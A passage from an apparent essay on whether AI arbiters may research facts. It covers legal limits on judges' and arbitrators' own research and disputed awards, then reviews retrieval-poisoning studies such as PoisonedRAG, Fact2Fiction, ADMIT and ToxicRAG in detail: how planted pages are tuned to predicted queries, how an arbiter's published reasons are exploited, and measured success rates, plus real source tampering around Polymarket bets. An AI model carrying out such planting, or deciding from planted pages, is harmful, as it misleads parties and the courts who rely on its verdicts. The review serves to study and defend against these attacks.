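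According to Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit*, the full court divided four to four on whether to rehear the case, so the decision stood. Dorf on Law's *Judge Posner and Internet Research* (2015) defended Posner by arguing that appeal judges, including those of the Supreme Court, go outside the record all the time. That may be true, but the fact that a practice is common does little to justify it.

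The weakest part of Posner's position is that the prison staff had no chance to comment on the websites before the court reversed a judgment in their favour. He could have sent both sides the Mayo Clinic's page and given them two weeks to respond. Hamilton would still have denied that the court had authority to do the research, but his complaint about fairness would have been much weaker.

Posner also had reason to trust the manufacturer because a drug company takes grave risks if it misdescribes its own product. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on who wrote the page. The manufacturer was not a party to Rowe's case and had written its advice for every customer. An arbiter would have no such reason to trust a roofing guide that the builder wrote last week, though it might look much the same.

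### What a judge may look up

The main exception to the ban on judges' own research is judicial notice, by which a court accepts a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the fact must be either generally known in the court's area or easy to determine from sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". Posner's example was an earlier case in which his court had used a weather website to find out when it got dark on a particular night.

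In the roof dispute, official weather records for 2 March would probably qualify, but the local price of a new roof would not, since estimates differ. The minimum slope is harder to classify because the parties might disagree about which edition of the installation guide applied when the builder laid the membrane.

In December 2017, the ethics committee of the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 478 on judges' use of the internet. Gurevich's *How Far Can the Bench Go?* sets out its reasoning. The committee started from Rule 2.9(C) of the association's model code for judges, which forbids a judge to investigate the facts of a case independently, except for judicial notice. It distinguished adjudicative facts (who did what, when, how and why) from legislative facts, general facts that help a court decide questions of law or policy. Research into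 legislative facts raises fewer concerns about fairness.

A judge may not freely look up a minimum slope, even though it is not a fact about who did what. Under the committee's main test, if information is "of factual consequence in determining the case", the parties must have the chance to test it. The passages in McGuireWoods' *ABA-478* apply the same limit to general reading on a subject. A judge may read about how flat roofs drain in order to follow the evidence, but not in order to decide whether this gutter caused this leak. That limit is probably hard for a human judge to keep to, because people can't choose to forget what they have read.

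McKoski adds that judges must tell the parties and let them respond before taking judicial notice of an adjudicative fact, and that they cannot get around the ban by having a clerk or an intern run the search. It would be odd if they were allowed to have a language model run it.

The opinion is advisory and has limited authority, though Liou and Tran list three court decisions that had cited it with approval by 2019. Pileggi (2018), in *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges' Use of Internet for Factual Research*, notes that the code of conduct for federal judges has no rule like 2.9(C). Gurevich also asks whether the opinion applies to arbitrators. The model code defines a judge as anyone authorised to perform judicial functions and gives magistrates and referees as examples, but does not mention arbitrators.

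### What an arbitrator must show the parties

Another reason for arbitrators to disclose what they find is that courts may otherwise refuse to enforce their awards. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) describes the two main texts. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, requires the tribunal to give each party a full opportunity to present its case. The New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing awards across borders, lets a court refuse to enforce an award if a party could not present its case. A builder who loses because of an undisclosed forum post would have a fair argument under either.

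Many legal systems let arbitrators research the law themselves, but Aceris Law, a firm that specialises in arbitration, advises them to put a new legal point to the parties if it could change the outcome. There is more reason to do this with a new fact, because the parties usually know more about the facts than the arbitrator does.

Two sets of guidelines deal specifically with AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center published one in April 2024, and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, published the other in 2025. Both forbid arbitrators to hand over their decisions to AI, but an arbitrator could weigh all the evidence personally, as that rule requires, and still rely on a web page that neither party has seen.

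According to Aceris Law's *When Arbitrators Use AI* (2025), Guideline 7 of the Silicon Valley guidelines forbids an arbitrator to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. If an AI tool cannot cite verifiable sources, the arbitrator must not assume that such sources exist. Aceris Law mentions no matching rule about outside facts in the Ciarb guideline, which tells arbitrators to check AI output independently and encourages them to consult the parties about which tools they use.

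This kind of checking is meant to catch invented sources, so a planted page would pass, because it exists and contains what the AI reported. Disclosure helps more, because it at least shows the page to the person with the most reason to doubt it, although that person may be unable to find out who wrote it.

An AI that searches only the parties' own papers raises a different and smaller problem. In December 2025, ACR-GNY, a New York association of mediators and arbitrators, asked in *AI in Arbitration* (2025) whether this counts as independent research. Several arbitrators who replied thought it did not, since the tool stays within what the parties have filed, but one thought that any use of AI was independent research. Another comment dealt with outside material, advising that if AI leads an arbitrator to a relevant source, the arbitrator should show both parties the source itself and not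 the AI's account of it. These are a handful of comments on a website, but the advice is good because a party can investigate a page much more easily than a summary of one.

### Two challenges to awards

Parties have begun to ask courts to cancel awards because of AI. *LaPaglia v. Valve* began as a consumer's arbitration claim against the company that runs Steam, the online game store. LaPaglia accused Valve of overcharging through antitrust violations and of selling him a defective game. The hearing took ten days in December 2024. The last brief arrived on 23 December, and the arbitrator issued a 29-page award on 7 January. According to LaPaglia, the arbitrator was due to leave for the Galápagos that day.

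LaPaglia's petition to the court in April 2025 alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. It cited his hurry, his remark that he had once used ChatGPT to write a short article, and prose that seemed AI-written. LaPaglia's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a person had written one paragraph, and it replied that the style suggested AI. ChatGPT's answer is poor evidence, because language models are unreliable at recognising machine-written text.

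The petition also alleged that the award cited facts that were untrue and not in the record. Aceris Law treats this as a separate problem under Guideline 7, and it is the more relevant one here. An arbitrator who took unsupported facts from any source, including his own memory, would have denied the parties a chance to answer them. But the petition's argument about AI was that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by delegating. The court dismissed the amended petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on either allegation.

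The Quebec Superior Court did reach the merits of such a challenge in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it had beds available but no residents. Its contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but its association gave notice nearly three years after the health authority refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

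The only authorities Jeanniot cited for his own reasoning were one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitral award. None could be found, and the reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan inferred that Jeanniot had delegated part of his task to AI and failed to check the result. Sheehan set Jeanniot's award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

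Jeanniot's conclusion may well have been correct. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice clause in a construction contract. But he held that the parties were entitled to the chosen arbitrator's own reasoning, and that they could reasonably believe real research would have made Jeanniot reconsider. He added that arbitrators may use research assistants, and that a less serious misuse of AI might not justify setting aside an award.

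The Quebec case is about delegation and invented law. It does not decide whether an arbitrator may look up facts, and the claimants withdrew their argument that they had been denied a hearing. It comes close to the subject in one passage, where Sheehan quoted an earlier ruling that arbitrators must not communicate with third parties about a case once they have begun to deliberate. Reading a web page is not normally communication, but a page that one party wrote for the arbiter to find is much like a private letter to the arbiter.

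The American debate has also focused on delegation. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act requires a human arbitrator, so courts could not enforce an award that AI made alone even if both parties had agreed to it. If Evans is right, a human must approve the AI arbiter's decision, but this requirement doesn't settle what either of them may look up.

### When the parties' evidence is better

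In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), the economist Hyun Song Shin compared an arbitrator who decides from what two biased parties present (the adversarial procedure) with one who investigates independently (the inquisitorial procedure). He assumed that the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. He found that the arbitrator is more likely to be right under the adversarial procedure, even if the arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average. This is because the arbitrator can learn from a party's silence, just as it can from a search that should have found something and did not.

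A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the membrane has the manufacturer's approval for the roof. The builder, who knows the trade, has a 90% chance of holding proof of whether it does. The homeowner has a 50% chance, and an arbiter that searches has a 70% chance, the average of the two. Each party produces its proof only if the proof helps its case.

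If the arbiter relies on its own search, it finds nothing 30% of the time and has to guess, so it is wrong in 15% of disputes. If it relies on the parties and rules against the builder when neither produces proof, it is wrong only when the membrane is approved and the builder cannot show it, which happens in 5% of disputes (0.5 × 0.1). If it rules against the homeowner instead, it is wrong when the membrane is unapproved and the homeowner cannot show it, which happens in 25% of disputes (0.5 × 0.5).

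Let p be the chance that the party with the burden of proof holds the evidence, and q the chance that the arbiter's own search finds it. Relying on the parties' evidence gives an error rate of ½(1 − p), and relying on the search gives ½(1 − q). The parties' evidence is better whenever p is greater than q, and the arbiter should put the burden on whichever party is better informed. That is the builder for the minimum slope, and probably the homeowner for the phone call on 3 March, since the homeowner would have made the call.

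Courts usually put the burden on the claimant, regardless of which party knows more, and an AI arbiter that does so automatically may lose the whole advantage of hearing from the parties. Shin's reasoning also suggests another way to decide Rowe's case. The prison had doctors and lawyers, and could easily have obtained good evidence on the timing of the pills if any existed. The court could therefore have held the thinness of Wolfe's statement against the prison without looking at any websites.

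An arbiter can combine the two procedures by reading what the parties file and also searching. In this example, that reduces errors to 1.5% (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3), provided the search succeeds or fails independently of what the parties hold. This is the best argument for letting an arbiter search, but it assumes that neither party can steer the search, even though the search may fail. Shin could reasonably assume this about a human investigator in 1998.

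Now suppose the builder plants a page saying that the manufacturer approves the membrane. In half of all disputes, the arbiter finds this page and believes it unless the homeowner has filed the real guide.

| What the arbiter relies on | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|
| Its own search, with no planting | 15% |
| The parties' evidence, burden on the homeowner | 25% |
| The parties' evidence, burden on the builder | 5% |
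| The parties' evidence and a search, burden on the builder, no planting | 1.5% |
| The same, with the builder's planted page | about 13% |

Nearly all the errors in the last row come from disputes in which the membrane is unapproved, the homeowner has no proof and the arbiter finds the planted page (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). Without the search, the arbiter would have decided all of these disputes correctly, because the builder would have had no proof to submit and would have lost. The planted page takes the place of that proof, so the arbiter no longer learns anything from the builder's failure to submit any.

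Parties can also forge exhibits, which violates Shin's other assumption. But the arbiter knows which party filed each exhibit and whose interest it serves, whereas the planted page seems to come from someone with no interest in the roof.

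## How can a planted document change a verdict?

To change a verdict, a planted document must rank among the few pages that the model reads, and it must then move the model to the verdict that the document's author wants. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. They study retrieval poisoning, which means adding documents to a collection to change the answers of a system that searches it. Researchers have since used fewer documents and beaten more careful systems, but every attack still has to meet both conditions.

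### Getting into the top five

Suppose the arbiter in the roof dispute searches for the membrane's minimum slope with a retriever that ranks pages by cosine similarity alone, and the model reads the top five. The five best genuine pages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.60. But the builder has planted three pages, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. They displace the three lowest-scoring genuine pages, so three of the five pages the model reads are the builder's.

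The genuine pages at 0.71, 0.66 and 0.60 are still online, but the model never sees them. If one of them is the manufacturer's installation guide, the builder has got rid of the best evidence in the case without touching it. This could easily happen, because a forty-page guide that also covers primers, fixings and drainage may match a question about slope less closely than a short page about nothing else. (Many systems cut long documents into passages before scoring them, which makes this less likely.)

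For the arbiter to read a single planted page, that page only has to score higher than the fifth genuine page, which scores 0.60. Pushing out all the genuine pages takes more planted pages and higher scores. The builder already has three planted pages and would fill all five places with two more that scored above 0.82. If the builder had only the three and the arbiter read eight pages instead of five, it would read all the genuine pages as well as the planted ones.

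A planted document can easily score high in a collection that ranks by similarity, because the planter writes it with the arbiter's query in mind. The people who wrote the genuine pages were writing for customers. Zou and colleagues included the target question in each planted text to make the text more similar to the query.

### Moving the model

Zou and colleagues also tested what happens when a text meets only one of the conditions. They used Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each question they chose a wrong answer and added five texts, and the model read the top five passages. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gave the attacker's chosen answer.

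| Content of the five texts | Planted share of what the model read | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and a false account | 96% | 97% |

Planted texts that only repeat the question fill all of the top five search results but have almost no effect on the verdict, because they give the model no reason to believe the wrong answer. False accounts that are not tuned to the question fill about half of those places, which is often enough to change the verdict.

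Zou and colleagues first posted this work in February 2024, and later researchers use it as the baseline. Their attacker could not see the collection or try out the retriever or the model. The attack succeeded on 99% and 91% of questions from two other benchmarks, and on 95% of the Natural Questions set when the collection grew to 21 million Wikipedia passages. A large collection gives very little protection because the retriever is built to find the few closest matches among millions of passages, and it finds planted ones just as efficiently.

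The 97% is less impressive than it looks. With five planted texts and k set to five, the model read hardly anything else, and a careful person given only false pages would also get the answer wrong. When Zou and colleagues varied the mix, the attack's success rate was very high when four or five of the five texts were planted, and lower when fewer were. It also fell as k rose above five and the model read more genuine passages. The scoring was a little generous too, since it counted any reply that contained the wrong answer. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies, the attack's success rate against it dropped from 97% to 92%.

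### Why sub-questions get in the way

PoisonedRAG plants texts that imitate the question the attacker expects. An arbiter that splits a claim into sub-questions may never use that wording in a search. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A generic attack plants texts in which Connery's friends confirm the letter. But a system that checks the claim in parts also searches for the kind of source that first published the story. The planted texts match that query poorly, so the system reads genuine pages, which trace the story to the satirical website Scoopertino.

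He and colleagues attacked two systems of this kind, using claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark. InFact, which won the first AVeriTeC competition, writes its sub-questions at the start and answers them in turn. DEFAME adjusts its searches after each round. For comparison, the team also attacked a simple system that searches for the claim itself. They kept only claims that a system had correctly judged true or false before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. An attack succeeded if it reversed the verdict.

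Each claim came with its own collection of web documents, 823 on average. The poisoning budget, which is the number or share of documents an attacker can add, ranged from 1% to 8% in the main tests, or roughly 8 to 66 documents per claim.

| System | Budget | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| Simple | 8% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% |
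| DEFAME | 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 1% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| InFact | 8% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim helps against PoisonedRAG. At the larger budget, the attack reversed 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts, compared with 42.4% for DEFAME and 45.3% for InFact, which both split the claim.

Splitting seems to work differently in InFact and DEFAME. At the 1% budget, planted texts made up 69% of what the simple system retrieved but only 25% of what InFact retrieved, so InFact mostly blocked them at the ranking stage. DEFAME retrieved nearly the same share as the simple system (66%) but still reversed fewer verdicts, presumably because many of those texts did not answer the sub-question the model was working on.

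### How Fact2Fiction gets around them

Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues designed, copies the way the system works. It splits the claim into up to ten sub-questions of its own and chooses a consistent set of false answers, one for each. It then predicts the searches that each sub-question will lead to and writes texts to match them.

The attacker also uses the system's explanations. Fact-checking systems usually publish one with each verdict, and He and colleagues assumed that the attacker could submit the claim beforehand and read the explanation. It identifies the evidence that decided the verdict, so the attacker can contradict that evidence directly and spend most of the budget on the sub-questions that counted most. If an arbiter's draft reasons in the roof dispute relied on the minimum slope, a builder who had seen them would plant pages about slope rather than the price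 of a new roof.

He et al. report that Fact2Fiction has success rates "8.9%–21.2% higher" than PoisonedRAG's, by which they mean percentage points. Both ends of the range come from tests on DEFAME, where PoisonedRAG's success rate was 33.5% and Fact2Fiction's 42.4% at the smallest of the four main budgets, and 42.4% and 63.6% at the largest. These are relative improvements of about a quarter and a half. On InFact, the gain was 10.2 points at the smallest budget and 14.6 at the largest. On the simple system, it was only one point at the 1% budget, as one would expect if the advantage comes from planning for sub-questions.

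The team also removed parts of the attack one at a time. With the smallest budget, concentrating the texts on the right sub-questions mattered most. When the attacker spread them evenly, success on InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6%, below PoisonedRAG. Using the arbiter's reasons to choose what the texts should contradict added only two or three points. With the largest budget, the attacker had enough texts to cover everything, and guessing the right searches became the most valuable part. Without it, success on DEFAME fell from 63.6% to 49.4%. The reasons helped most when the attacker could plant only a few documents, which is relevant to whether an arbiter should publish them.

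A party to a dispute may not need to reverse a finding to win. If the homeowner has the burden of proof, the builder wins by making the arbiter unsure whether the membrane was unsuitable. In tests by He and colleagues with 1% of the documents planted, Fact2Fiction reversed 46.0% of InFact's verdicts but made 65.3% of them wrong, including changes to "not enough evidence". Some of these errors would probably have occurred without planting, because the researchers ran the models with randomness turned on and started from claims that the system had got right once, some of which it would have got wrong on a second run.

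Sub-questions also protect respondents in legal disputes better than claimants. In the Connery example, one good answer is enough to refute the whole claim, because all the sub-questions bear on whether one letter existed. But a legal claim often has separate elements, and the claimant has to prove each of them. Suppose an honest claimant must prove three points, and planting gives the respondent an independent 40% chance of overturning each finding. The respondent wins by overturning any one of them, which happens 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). A dishonest claimant who must establish three false points at the same odds succeeds 6% of the time (0.4³ = 0.064).

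Systems that search in several steps and revise their research plan as they read have a further weakness, because the evidence they find early determines what they look for next. According to *FORGE* (2026), one planted document found early can steer the plan so that later searches bring in more planted documents. If an early page mentions a nonexistent exemption for sheltered roofs, the model may well search for that exemption by name, and only the builder has written about it.

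### A few passages beside good evidence

In many of these experiments, most of the text retrieved was planted. At the 8% budget, planted text made up 95% of what DEFAME retrieved. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack can also succeed when the model is given credible evidence as well.

The experiment used 100 claims from each of four benchmarks, half of them true and half false, all of which GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence. For each claim, the attacker planted one to five short passages. The attacker doesn't need access to the target system or to the reasons it gives. It searches the web for genuine evidence against the verdict it wants, gives a sample of that evidence to its own fact-checking model along with the passage, and rewrites the passage until the model returns that verdict or fifty attempts have failed. So before a passage is planted, it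 has usually produced the wanted verdict despite some genuine counter-evidence.

With five planted passages and k at five, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on average across 11 models. With k at ten, at least half of what the model read was genuine, and the average was still 75%. The results for GPT-4o with k at ten show how much the number of passages matters:

| Benchmark | PoisonedRAG, one passage | ADMIT, one passage | PoisonedRAG, five passages | ADMIT, five passages |
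|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general knowledge) | 19% | 44% | 49% | 63% |
| HealthVer (health) | 22% | 21% | 43% | 59% |
| SciFact (science) | 28% | 48% | 75% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 37% | 40% | 62% | 67% |

Both attacks got nearly all their passages into the top ten, so the difference between them comes from the second condition. ADMIT's passages are more persuasive when the model also has accurate evidence. One of the claims was that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. Flat denials and an invented historical reform failed against the attacker's test model, but a passage succeeded by describing Amsterdam as the constitutional capital and The Hague as the capital in practice. In the roof dispute, a similar page would include the two-degree minimum and give some reason why it did not apply to this roof.

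The attack does not always work, and some passages misled only the weaker models. For the claim that the sea level around Tuvalu is not rising, three models received the same planted passage about a leaked ministry report. Llama 3.3 accepted it, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but based their verdicts on the genuine evidence.

Planted passages succeeded much more often when GPT-4o's initial verdicts were less certain. Wu and colleagues sorted a separate set of FEVER claims by the verdicts GPT-4o gave from memory and from clean evidence. Five planted passages succeeded on 52% of claims where both verdicts were right, 75% where one was "supported" and the other "refuted", and 98% where GPT-4o had found too little information both times.

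This last result probably matters most for an arbiter. No genuine page would contradict a planted one about the homeowner's phone call on 3 March. So planting is most likely to work on the private facts that genuine sources cannot settle.

Wu and colleagues also attacked a system that wrote its own queries and searched repeatedly, and they succeeded on 88% to 94% of claims. Sub-questions have been found to weaken generic attacks, but they probably helped little here because most of these claims are short and state a single fact, such as the year someone became mayor of Minneapolis. There is little to split, so the system's queries stay close to the claim. Claims in AVeriTeC and in arbitration are usually more complicated.

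The models in these tests judged only text, whereas a working arbiter can also see a page's publisher and date. It should give less weight to a page about an obscure membrane if the page comes from a two-week-old site. Wu and colleagues did not test this, so it is hard to estimate how much it would reduce the success rates.

### A single document

An attacker who can plant only one document can still succeed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack that uses one text per question and presents the correct answer as outdated. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea with a planted document that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities.

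Such a story exploits the main reason for letting a model search, which is to pick up facts that changed after its training. A model that rejected every page announcing a change would lose that benefit. If the manufacturer really had lowered the membrane's minimum slope last spring, its notice would look a lot like one of these documents.

ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark and the model. It did better than every rival attack in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, succeeded on 22% to 46%.

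The higher success rates, 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, come from very small collections. Lu and colleagues indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages together with 100 planted documents, one for each question, so nearly half the collection was planted and a planted document was almost certain to be read. Success was between 61% and 63% on MS-MARCO, a benchmark of web searches, where the collection held 9,139 genuine passages. The four target models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single run. The Natural Questions figures are therefore a poor guide to what one web page could do to a commercial arbiter.

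The MS-MARCO results also suggest a tension between the two conditions. PoisonedRAG's runs put a planted document in the top five for 88% of the questions but succeeded on at most 43%. ToxicRAG's runs did so for only 66% but succeeded on 61% to 63%, so the attack nearly always worked when the model read a planted document. A fuller, more convincing story is probably less similar to the query because it contains more text about other things.

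### Newer models

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models more recent than GPT-4o and o1-mini on shopping advice. The models could search 72,039 real web pages and open any of them. The researchers mixed in 770 planted pages promoting invented brands, and wrote these in three versions. The first only asserted the brand's merits, the second worked them into a natural-looking guide or review, and the third added apparent ratings, certificates and test reports.

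| Model | Bare assertion | Natural context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model came across an invented brand and then recommended it, even weakly. They are lower than most of the success rates for older models, but the experiments differ too much for a fair comparison. The ten models got worse at recognising bad evidence as the pages grew more elaborate. With ordinary instructions, they searched for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new, genuine page in only about 2% of cases.

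An AI can more easily recommend the wrong product than decide a case wrongly. A shopping answer can list five products, and including a doubtful one does little harm, whereas an arbiter has to answer one question and give reasons. The experiment also used invented brands, so there were no genuine pages about them to contradict the planted ones. In that respect it resembles a dispute about a private phone call more than one about a published minimum slope.

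### How a party differs from a laboratory attacker

A party to a dispute has several advantages over the attackers in these papers, one of which is time. The builder knows from the day of the contract which membrane will go on the roof and how steep the roof is, and can guess what an argument would be about. If the builder publishes a page then, it will be a year or two old when the arbiter finds it and will look much less suspicious than one that appeared after the first complaint.

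The parties also write the claims that the arbiter turns into queries, whereas the attackers in these papers cannot change the question. A builder can use the same unusual technical term in a planted page and in the formal response to the claim, and the model is quite likely to search for that term. Even without this influence, a planter can succeed with only a rough idea of the query. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions in Natural Questions after planting their texts, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%.

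Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found another reason why the exact wording of a search matters little. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to research systems that each send out many different searches. The searches kept returning the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. In a simulation that left the live web untouched, the researchers added as few as 13 words to the search snippet of one such page. When the search returned the altered snippet, 38% to 51% of the resulting reports mentioned the name the researchers were promoting. A builder who wanted to influence answers about flat roofs in general could look for a thread of this kind, but there may not be one relevant to a dispute about one unusual membrane.

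A party may also control records that look genuine because most of their contents are. The planted texts in PoisonedRAG, Fact2Fiction and ADMIT are passages of about 30 to 50 words with no history. A builder, by contrast, has a company website, a job log, invoices and perhaps an account on a platform shared by the whole project team. If the arbiter searches that platform, one altered entry among hundreds of genuine ones will be much harder to notice than a new, anonymous roofing guide.

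Companies that often have the same dispute can learn from each one. Fact2Fiction depends on reading the system's reasons before planting anything. A homeowner with one roof normally sees those reasons only in the award, after the case is over, but a builder with disputes over forty similar roofs can read the first award and prepare for the other thirty-nine cases.

However, a party to the dispute is an obvious suspect. The attackers in these experiments are anonymous, and the target systems do not check who would benefit from a page. Planting works best on private facts such as the 3 March call, but it is also easiest to guess who planted a page about those. The builder would be a less obvious source of a wrong figure for the minimum slope, since a careless roofer or an overeager distributor might also have published it.

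A party that plants a page also faces an opponent with a strong interest in exposing it. None of the target systems in these papers had an opponent who could read the planted text and reply to it. The homeowner can file the real installation guide, and if the arbiter gives every exhibit directly to the model, no number of planted pages can keep the model from seeing it. That protection is lost if the system stores the exhibits with the web pages and retrieves only the top five documents from the mixture.

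The opponent might plant pages too. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set seven attack methods against one another in random groups, with each attacker promoting a different wrong answer to the same question. The success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 74% when it was the only attack to 8% when it had rivals. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because attackers who want different answers cannot all succeed. The strongest method still succeeded 58% of the time against rivals, so if both parties planted pages, the verdict might go to whichever was better at it.

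The biggest difference may be that in most of these experiments, the researchers added their documents directly to the collection that the system searched. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic for private or curated collections, and that on the open web, someone who plants a page cannot count on a search engine to return it. The builder can put a page online in an afternoon, but getting a public search engine to rank it above the manufacturer's own site is much harder. Businesses spend more than $80 billion a year trying to improve their search rankings.

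## Has anyone planted or altered a source outside the laboratory?

People have planted or altered sources to win bets and to sell things, though nobody seems to have documented a case before an AI arbiter. Between November 2025 and April 2026, people altered, apparently altered or tried to alter the sources that would settle three sets of bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Those bets were settled by token holders or under Polymarket's own rules, without an AI arbiter. Interfering with them was also easier than what the builder with the roofing guide had to do, because everyone already knew which source would be used and it didn't have to rank high in search results. A separate problem is that AI search tools sometimes repeat a page simply because nothing else exists on its subject.

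### An edit to a war map

The Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front lines in Ukraine. It makes the map for officials, soldiers and journalists, but Polymarket often uses it to settle bets on the war. One such bet was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. Traders had put $1.3 million into it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Most observers thought a Russian capture extremely unlikely, so a $100 bet on it could return a profit of as much as $33,000.

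Shortly before Polymarket settled the question, someone edited the map to show Russian forces in control of a key intersection in Myrnohrad. Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on Russia, and by the next morning the edit had disappeared.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) admits to an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15 to 16 November, US Eastern time, and does not mention betting. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, which broke the story, says the false advance appeared just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington, well before that night. The two accounts would agree if 404 Media's date were one day too early.

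On 18 November the institute removed the name of one of its geospatial researchers from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, but the institute has not confirmed this. The article does not link any of the winning bets to the researcher, so the motive is an inference from the timing. Someone with the right password could have made the edit in a few minutes, though perhaps at the risk of losing their job. The article mentions no attempt by Polymarket to recover the winnings.

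Some traders suspect that this was not the first time. On 29 October, just before another bet was due to settle, the institute's map showed Russia in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, showed no such advance. This is weak evidence, because front lines are hard to establish and people who lose bets tend to suspect cheating. Comparing maps is still a sensible check, because anyone who had looked at a second map of Myrnohrad before paying out would have had a reason to wait.

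The institute objects to the use of its maps for betting and never agreed to it. It now puts a note on the map while its staff are making changes and another when the day's version is final. Before November 2025, someone reading the map at six in the morning could not tell a finished assessment from work in progress, and a program fetching it automatically could not have told either.

### A report that bettors wanted rewritten

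On 10 March 2026, during the war between Israel and Iran, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. People had bet on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, an intercepted missile did not count, even if its debris landed in Israel and did damage. Fabian's report suggested that the missile had not been intercepted. The Israeli military's daily report did not mention a strike, and some traders argued that debris from an interception had caused the explosion.

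About $200,000 was at stake when the day ended, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). The bet then went to the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes, and while they argued, traders wagered another $7 million. By then they were betting on how the voters would decide, and one trader stood to win $1.6 million. (Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, perhaps because he counts the bets differently.)

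In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes growing pressure to change his article. The first person to write politely claimed that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their accounts, and asked Fabian to update his article or explain why it was right. A second man wrote several times asking him to change the text to "interceptor debris". A journalist at another outlet passed on the same request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have money on the bet and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Then a man calling himself Haim sent messages listing details of Fabian's family, counting down the minutes and threatening to spend at least $900,000 to "finish" him. He also offered Fabian money to give in.

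Fabian went to the police and published the story. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities. The report stayed as it was, and on 16 March the bet was still open, with prices strongly favouring a strike.

Fabian told The Washington Post that he had considered changing the report because the detail "doesn't really matter". He decided against it partly because the same people would then have made more demands. Whether a missile or its debris fell in a wood matters very little to a newspaper, so an editor might well agree to a polite request for a correction without much checking. A distributor would have even less reason to refuse a builder's friendly email asking for a small change to a product page.

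The bettors may also have been right about the missile. Fabian was confident that it was a warhead, given the size of the explosion and what the military had told him privately, but a military spokesperson had nothing to add when the Post asked. A reader who sincerely believed the article was wrong would have sent much the same first email. If Fabian had changed his report, readers of the new version could not have known whether he did so because of evidence, money or fear.

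Somebody also forged a reply from Fabian. A screenshot of his email exchange with the second man circulated on X, altered so that Fabian seemed to confirm the interception and promise a correction. Of everything the bettors tried, this came closest to planting a source, and it didn't need Fabian's cooperation. Several people who saw the screenshot wrote to Fabian to ask whether it was genuine. An arbiter that only searches the web cannot ask him, and it might have found the screenshot and taken it for a retraction.

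### A temperature spike at the airport

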